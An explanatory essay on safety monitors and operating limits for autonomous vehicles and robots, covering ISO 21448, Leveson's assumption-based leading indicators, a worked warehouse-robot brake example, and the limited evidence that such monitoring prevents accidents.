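A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to drive itself, including the type of road, the speed and the weather. *Workflows for safety engineers*, a guide from the standards body ASAM, gives the example of driving on a highway at medium speed in reduced visibility. Its example of a hazardous condition is a gap of less than 1 metre to the vehicle ahead at more than 10 kilometres per hour. A car can have both kinds of rule, with the gap rule applying while the car drives itself within its domain. *Systematic Specification of a Service Safety Monitor for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes a monitor whose rules depend on the vehicle's operating mode and surroundings.

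A guard can also base permission on how reliable its information is. In the robot guard that Woodman and colleagues built in Bristol, each sensor value comes with a confidence level. A motor may run only if the value is within its limits and the confidence is high enough.

The required confidence depends on the possible harm. One rule slows the robot when it carries an object near a person. The researchers multiply a weight for the severity of the harm (1.5) by a weight for the risk to one person (0.5) to get 0.75. A rule that allows movement would need a confidence of at least 0.75, but this one restricts it and so needs only 0.25. The robot therefore slows down even when it is quite unsure that someone is there.

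They tested the idea on a simulated distance sensor. The robot had to stop moving forward if an obstacle was less than 200 millimetres away or if the confidence fell below 0.7. They introduced two false readings 50 milliseconds apart and, in a second test, a complete sensor failure. In both tests the confidence fell below 0.7 and triggered the rule.

The rule they describe lets the robot move only when the guard has good evidence that the way is clear. But the rule printed in their paper stops the robot only if an obstacle is close and the confidence is at least 0.7, so a robot with a dead sensor would keep driving.

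The confidence level also has a weakness. The researchers calculate it as:

- confidence = 2r − σ / n

Here r is the required confidence, n is the number of readings and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. The formula detects an erratic sensor but not one that is consistently wrong. A sensor that reports 1,000 millimetres every time gets the highest possible score, even if the wall is 300 millimetres away. The score is also not a probability, since identical readings score 1.4 when the required confidence is 0.7.

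Some of the guard's 22 rules depend on what should happen during the task. One stops the robot if its weight changes when the task shouldn't change it, for example because someone has put something on it. The researchers acknowledge that stopping after any error or unexpected event can interrupt the robot's work.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a machine check whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator approved it. They point out that approval often assumes a finite, unchanging set of hazards that analysts can identify beforehand. In their design, the machine has one model of its own parts and another of its safety limits, and it compares the two while it works. For instance, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only ten times, the machine can treat it as faulty. Incorrect readings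 are harder to detect if they arrive at the expected rate.

The paper's main example is a drone that must send its status to the ground at least once a second. When its antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can no longer send and reports a violation. But the drone's model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. If only receiving has failed, the drone still meets the requirement and may continue. Otherwise it looks for another way to send or, in the worst case, makes an emergency landing.

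Fisher and colleagues describe an architecture but report no trial. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand from the safety documents, and they do not cover how a machine would get back within its limits.

### Where the boundary fails

An operating domain is also a list, in this case of variables. "Highway, medium speed, reduced visibility" does not include ice, so a guard that checks only these three would permit driving on an icy highway. Analysts can add the road surface to the list, but then the car needs a sensor for it.

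The guard therefore permits every situation that its sensors cannot distinguish from a cleared one. In the example with 1,000 situations, suppose 20 outside the permitted set look like cleared ones, and five of those are hazardous. The guard then leaves eight hazards open instead of three, the same number as the blocking guard in the second row of the table.

Leaving the domain can also be dangerous. The machine needs enough time and a safe fallback, and stopping is not always safe. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and its driver needs ten seconds to take over, the car must detect the edge of its domain at least 300 metres ahead. If its sensors detect a fog bank only 100 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about three seconds, so it must either brake hard in traffic or drive for several seconds in conditions that nobody has cleared.

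### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers on hazards that arise without any fault. It complements the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers inadequate specifications and inadequate performance, such as software that does not perceive its surroundings correctly. These problems are particularly relevant to machine learning, according to the standard. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse and remote operation but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. The standard is thus consistent with Leveson's point that a system can be dangerous when none of its parts has failed.

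ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether they are known or unknown to the engineers. LHP's *What are the key considerations for SOTIF-related software development?*, a guide from an engineering company, explains that a scenario combines a set of conditions with a sequence of events. The table shows what engineers can do about each kind of scenario.

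| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Change the design or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Nothing specific, since no harm follows | Search for such scenarios and estimate the remaining risk |

Engineers reduce the unknown unsafe area by finding scenarios and then making them safe. Suppose a car's camera mistakes the reflection of a low sun on a wet road for a lane marking. This unsafe scenario is unknown until a test driver encounters it. Engineers can then improve the software, prohibit automatic driving in those conditions or hand control to the driver. The standard includes all three types of measure. A prohibition shrinks the operating domain, so it works like a permit-only guard.

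Under the standard, engineers evaluate the remaining risk but do not have to prove that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain. They can use test driving to do this. If a fleet drives n kilometres without encountering an unknown unsafe scenario, the true rate of such encounters is below about 3 / n per kilometre, with 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below one in 10 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without an encounter. The calculation assumes that the test roads resemble the roads customers use, that the software stays the same and that someone notices each encounter. Testers can miss an encounter because a car can pass through an unsafe scenario without a near miss.

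The 2022 edition added a clause on what companies should observe once customers are using the system, and how they should evaluate and resolve the problems that appear.

### Watching the assumptions behind a limit

Cleared conditions stay safe only while the assumptions behind them hold. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool and an alarm for high temperatures. When staff turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, they also raised the alarm's threshold, so it could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had found that many safety devices did not work properly, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant repaired them.

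Leveson proposes recording every assumption that a safety constraint depends on and watching for signs, called assumption-based leading indicators, that the assumption is weakening. Each record states the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. Leveson wants people to plan the response beforehand because managers under pressure tend to explain warnings away.

The assumptions are of three kinds: that the original design was right, that people will build and operate the system as its designers expected, and that later changes will not undermine it. Leveson's *Identifying Leading Indicators Using STPA* illustrates them with TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. One requirement was based on the assumption that traffic would reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would not exceed that density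 for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on this figure, so aviation authorities need to know if traffic exceeds it.

Other assumptions were about people. Pilots were supposed to follow TCAS if it conflicted with an air traffic controller's instructions, and airlines were supposed to train them to do so. When two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one airline had not been giving this training for a long time. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done this at night. Checking the training records and the duty roster could have uncovered both problems before the collision.

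Engineers do not have to check every assumption continually. They can enforce some through the design, for instance with an interlock. Others need checking only after a particular change, such as new construction near the machine. Leveson calls this kind of change a signpost.

To choose which assumptions to monitor, Leveson asks whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how likely it is to fail. Estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. The estimate for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787 was one event in 10 million flight hours, which implies 0.005 events in the first 52,000 hours, but two occurred in that time. Leveson then ranks the assumptions that could plausibly fail by the severity of the hazards they relate to. The plausibility test may exclude very little, because nearly every assumption about human behaviour could plausibly fail.

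### The delivery robot's brake

The guard on the fictional warehouse robot from the STPA example applies the brake 1.9 metres from the edge of the loading dock. This allows 0.9 metres for delays and 1 metre for braking from the top speed of 2 metres per second. The braking distance is based on the assumption that the brake slows the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second.

Suppose a new robot's brake manages 2.5 and loses 0.1 each month through wear. The assumption stops holding after five months. After ten months the brake manages only 1.5, so the robot needs 2.23 metres to stop and would go 33 centimetres over the edge. If the robot rarely approaches the edge at full speed, people may not notice the problem before then.

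The engineers therefore record how quickly the robot slows in every full stop. They use an accelerometer, because the wheel sensor would register locked wheels on a wet floor as excellent braking. They set the warning level at 2.2. Braking falls to that level after three months, which leaves two months to service the brake. Until then, software limits the robot to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, 1.9 metres is enough to stop even if the braking falls to 0.92.

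They also have to decide which number to watch. If 19 stops reach 2.5 and one on a polished patch of floor reaches only 1.5, the average is 2.45, which looks acceptable, but the lowest value shows that the assumption has already failed in one place.

The robot's other assumptions need different checks:

| Assumption | How to check it | When | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift drivers slow down at the crossing | Measure their speed | One shift a week | Keep the robot out of the aisle while forklifts are working |
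| Operators look at the robot before releasing its brake | Record how soon they release it after an alert | Every month | Require a release button on the robot itself |
| The dock edge is where the map shows it | Survey the floor | After any building work | Keep the robot away until someone corrects the map |

The guard already checks one assumption itself when it rejects a position more than 0.2 seconds old. It cannot check whether an operator has looked at the robot, so people have to check that.

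This register, like any other list, can have gaps. Perhaps nobody recorded the assumption that the ceiling beacons stay where the installers put them. If one moves by half a metre, the guard will receive positions that are recent but wrong. Indicators that measure a result are less vulnerable to these gaps, because poor braking appears in the record whether the cause is a worn brake, a polished floor or heavier boxes.

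### Adding to the hazard list after release

Machines in service also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes several ways to find them, including recorded warnings, voluntary reports and observers who ride in the cockpit on normal flights. Recorded warnings reveal only dangers that someone has built a warning for, but reports and observers can also reveal dangers that no rule covers. Existing recordings can help once someone knows what to look for, as when Airbus searched its flight data after the Copenhagen landing.

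Near misses may give some warning of later accidents. A study by Yorio found that companies may be able to use data on past incidents to anticipate future ones. It also found more reports of near misses after fatal accidents, perhaps because the work had become more dangerous or because people had become more willing to report.

When engineers find a new hazard, they add a rule to a blocking guard and check it against the existing rules, or remove the hazardous conditions from a permit-only guard's permitted set. A permit-only guard's stops also show which conditions would be most useful to clear next. Using the stops this way can push a company to clear too much, because users complain about unnecessary stops every day, while a hazard in a larger permitted set may take years to cause an accident.

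### How much evidence there is

There is little evidence that monitoring assumptions prevents accidents. Leveson cites a trial of EWaSAP, a method that adds warning signs to STPA, at a drinking water treatment plant. It produced 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The trial shows that the method can produce signs that experienced people find useful, but not that any of these signs later warned of an accident.

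The approach may at least reduce how much data people have to watch. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month, none of which helped predict the accident. An early version of Leveson's method, applied to the safety organisation that NASA set up afterwards, produced a list of 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking. Leveson acknowledges that the approach needs more careful evaluation.

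Airlines would be a good place to monitor assumptions, because they can record more than 1,000 parameters per flight. *Monitoring safety during airline operations* (Scarinci, 2017) uses STPA to choose which of these parameters could show that an assumption no longer holds. *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline* (Braganza and Hirsch, 2025) demonstrates a similar idea, but all the data in the presentation are fictitious.

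Researchers have studied general indicators of workplace safety, such as audits and training, much more. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies, 27 of which gave evidence of a link with better outcomes, such as fewer injuries. All 48 were observational, and the reviewers judged only seven to have a low risk of bias. A company that carries out more audits may also have better equipment or more experienced staff, so these studies cannot show that the audits prevented injuries.

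The lack of trials matters less for some assumptions than for others. Engineers can calculate how far a robot will travel with a worn brake, so they do not need a trial to justify checking the brake. They cannot calculate how much a slow decline in operators' attention raises the risk of an accident, so they choose the indicator and warning level largely by judgement.
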